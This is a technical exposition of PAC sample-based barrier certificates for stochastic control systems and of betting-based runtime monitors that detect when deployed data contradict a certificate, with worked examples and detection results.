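Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*, build certificates directly from samples of the noise. They assume that the dynamics f are known and the noise distribution is not. One of their methods looks for a function h that is at most zero outside the safe set and satisfies

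h(f(x, ω)) ≥ γh(x), with 0 < γ < 1

for every safe state x and every sampled disturbance ω. As long as new disturbances also satisfy this inequality, a state where h is positive always leads to another such state. Results from learning theory then limit the chance that a new disturbance violates it.

Suppose the loop is xₜ₊₁ = 0.5xₜ + ωₜ, and the largest of 459 sampled disturbances has size 0.3. If the state is within 0.6 of zero, a disturbance of at most 0.3 keeps it there. The chance that 459 samples all miss the largest 1% of disturbances is 0.99⁴⁵⁹, or about 1%, so we have 99% confidence that a new disturbance exceeds 0.3 with probability at most 1%. If that bound holds, a loop that starts within 0.6 of zero stays there for ten steps with probability at least 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. A template with more coefficients needs more samples.

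This method is pessimistic because it counts every unusually large disturbance as a failure. Wu and colleagues therefore also search for stochastic barrier functions, using sample averages in place of expectations. This search tends to select functions that happen to perform well on the samples, so the proof requires an error bound that holds for all functions in the template at once, not just for one chosen in advance. They warn that some earlier sample-based proofs apply Chebyshev's inequality at this step without enough justification.

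Another approach is to test the finished candidate on fresh samples. *Barrier Certificates for Unknown Systems with Latent States and Polynomial Dynamics* (2025) does this for systems whose dynamics are also unknown.

To guarantee safety over an unlimited horizon, *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* first computes a set that no possible disturbance can push the state out of. It uses samples only to bound the probability of reaching that set safely within a finite time. The guarantee that the state then stays in the set forever therefore depends on knowing the full range of the noise in advance.

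### How the two probabilities combine

These guarantees involve the required safety probability p and the risk q of drawing misleading samples. With probability at least 1 − q over the samples, either the procedure rejects the candidate or the system is safe with probability at least p.

For q = 1% and p = 99%, the chance that the procedure accepts a certificate and a run then fails is at most 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01, or 1.99%. The noise is new in each run, but every run depends on the same samples, which the engineers draw once. If a thousand robots rely on the same certificate and its samples were misleading, none of them has the promised guarantee.

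The value q is also not the probability that an accepted certificate is wrong. If a procedure accepts only 2% of the data sets it might see and q is 1%, half of its acceptances could be wrong. A much smaller q makes this less of a concern. In the example above, reducing q from 1% to one in a million only triples the number of samples, to 1,375, while reducing the permitted chance of an oversized disturbance from 1% to 0.1% takes ten times as many.

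Wu and colleagues state their confidence separately for each starting state, so 99% confidence for each of a hundred states doesn't give 99% confidence for all of them together. The infinite-time guarantee covers all certified starting states at once.

Both kinds of guarantee assume that the samples come from the same distribution as the noise after deployment. A worn motor or a wet floor can make that assumption false.

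### Betting against a certificate

Giacobbe and colleagues propose a monitor that raises an alarm when data from the deployed system contradict the expected-decrease condition. The monitor accumulates evidence over many steps because W only has to fall on average, so a single increase does not prove a violation.

At each step, the monitor takes the observed change in W, subtracts the change that the condition allows on average, and divides by a constant that keeps the resulting score at or above −1. For the robot, W(x) = x should fall by 0.005 per step on average, and Giacobbe and colleagues divide by 0.02. A forward step scores

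(−0.01 + 0.005)/0.02 = −1/4

and a slip scores (0.01 + 0.005)/0.02 = 3/4. With the modelled slip probability of 1/4, the mean score is zero. On the slope between distances 7 and 3, the mean score equals the increase in the slip probability, so it is positive there and zero everywhere else.

The monitor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on the scores. Before each step it chooses a stake λ between 0 and 1, and after the step it multiplies its wealth by 1 + λ × score. With λ = 1/2, a slip multiplies the wealth by 1.375 and a forward step multiplies it by 0.875. These factors average 1 off the slope and 1.125 where the slip probability is 1/2, so the wealth tends to grow there.

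As long as the condition holds, the wealth is a nonnegative supermartingale for any choice of stakes. The monitor raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 1/δ, and by Ville's inequality the probability of a false alarm is at most δ, however long the monitor runs. For δ = 5%, the threshold is 20.

The stakes affect only how quickly the monitor detects a violation. Giacobbe and colleagues choose them by calculating which stake would have earned the most on past scores. They weight these scores equally or give more weight to recent ones or those from nearby states. The monitor can split its wealth among several such strategies and keep some in reserve without losing the false-alarm guarantee.

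Small violations take a long time to detect. With a suitable constant stake, all the wealth in one account and δ at 5%, the chance of an alarm within 678 steps is at least 90% if the mean score is 0.25. If the mean score is 0.01, the same formula gives about 424,000 steps.

The monitor also has to use some information about the system. If it used only the facts that W is nonnegative and should not rise on average, it would score a slip at distance 5 as 0.002 and a forward step as −0.002. The mean score would be positive only where slips are more likely than forward steps, and no slope in the experiments is like that.

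### Detection results

Giacobbe and colleagues tested the monitors on 18 synthetic settings, 18 control settings and 48 settings with neural policies, running each 50 times with δ = 5%. On the slope, the median delay was 441 to 670 steps from the robot's entry, depending on the weighting. At its average speed, the robot would have crossed at least a third of the slope by then.

The table shows how many of the 50 runs led to an alarm in six control settings, with the median delay in steps where at least half did:

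| Change to the system | Steps violating the condition | Equal weights | Recent scores | Nearby states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building, 8% heating loss | 24.9% | 0 | 0 | 50 (3,043) |
| Building, 12% heating loss | 37.6% | 0 | 0 | 50 (732) |
| Tanks, inflow bursts with probability 0.35 | 5.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tanks, inflow bursts with probability 0.45 | 11.0% | 0 | 0 | 34 (28,507) |
| Linear system, 5% weaker feedback | 100% | 19 | 12 | 16 |
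| Linear system, 20% weaker feedback | 100% | 50 (2,241) | 50 (1,349) | 50 (2,264) |

In the building, the condition fails only at some temperatures, and the average score over a whole run is negative, so a monitor that weights all scores equally has no basis for betting. A monitor that gives more weight to scores from nearby states can limit its bets to temperatures where earlier scores were positive. Across all the control settings, this version raised an alarm in 83.8% of runs, compared with 29.7% for the version with equal weights and 28.2% for the one based on recent scores.

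The neural settings use 16 policies and certificates from Badings and colleagues. When the monitors tested only whether W was rising on average, they raised an alarm in 43.1% of runs with nearby-state weights and in about 11% with the other two. Giacobbe and colleagues slowed down the dynamics to obtain longer runs and did not verify the certificates for the modified systems. Nobody knows in which runs the condition failed, so these percentages are neither detection rates nor false-alarm rates.

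### Interpreting an alarm

Even with a false-alarm limit of 5% per unchanged machine, most of a monitor's alarms could be false. Suppose ten out of a thousand machines have changed since deployment and the monitor detects all ten. The other 990 could produce up to about 50 false alarms.

The specification may still hold after a correct alarm. On the mildest slope in the experiments, the robot gets closer by 0.00375 per step on average at the steepest point. This is less than the required 0.005, so an alarm would be correct, but W(x) = x still proves that the robot arrives if we lower the required decrease.

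A certificate can be invalid even if a monitor raises no alarm. The linear system with 5% weaker feedback violated the condition at every step, yet each monitor raised no alarm in more than half the runs. A monitor also checks only the states that the system visits.

An alarm can come too late to prevent harm. With the scores above, a slip multiplies the robot's wealth by at most 1.75, so five slips in a row raise it to at most 16.4, below the threshold of 20. But five slips are enough to take the robot from distance 10 to 10.05, the limit it was not supposed to reach. Giacobbe and colleagues leave it to future work to design methods that use alarms to override or repair the policy.
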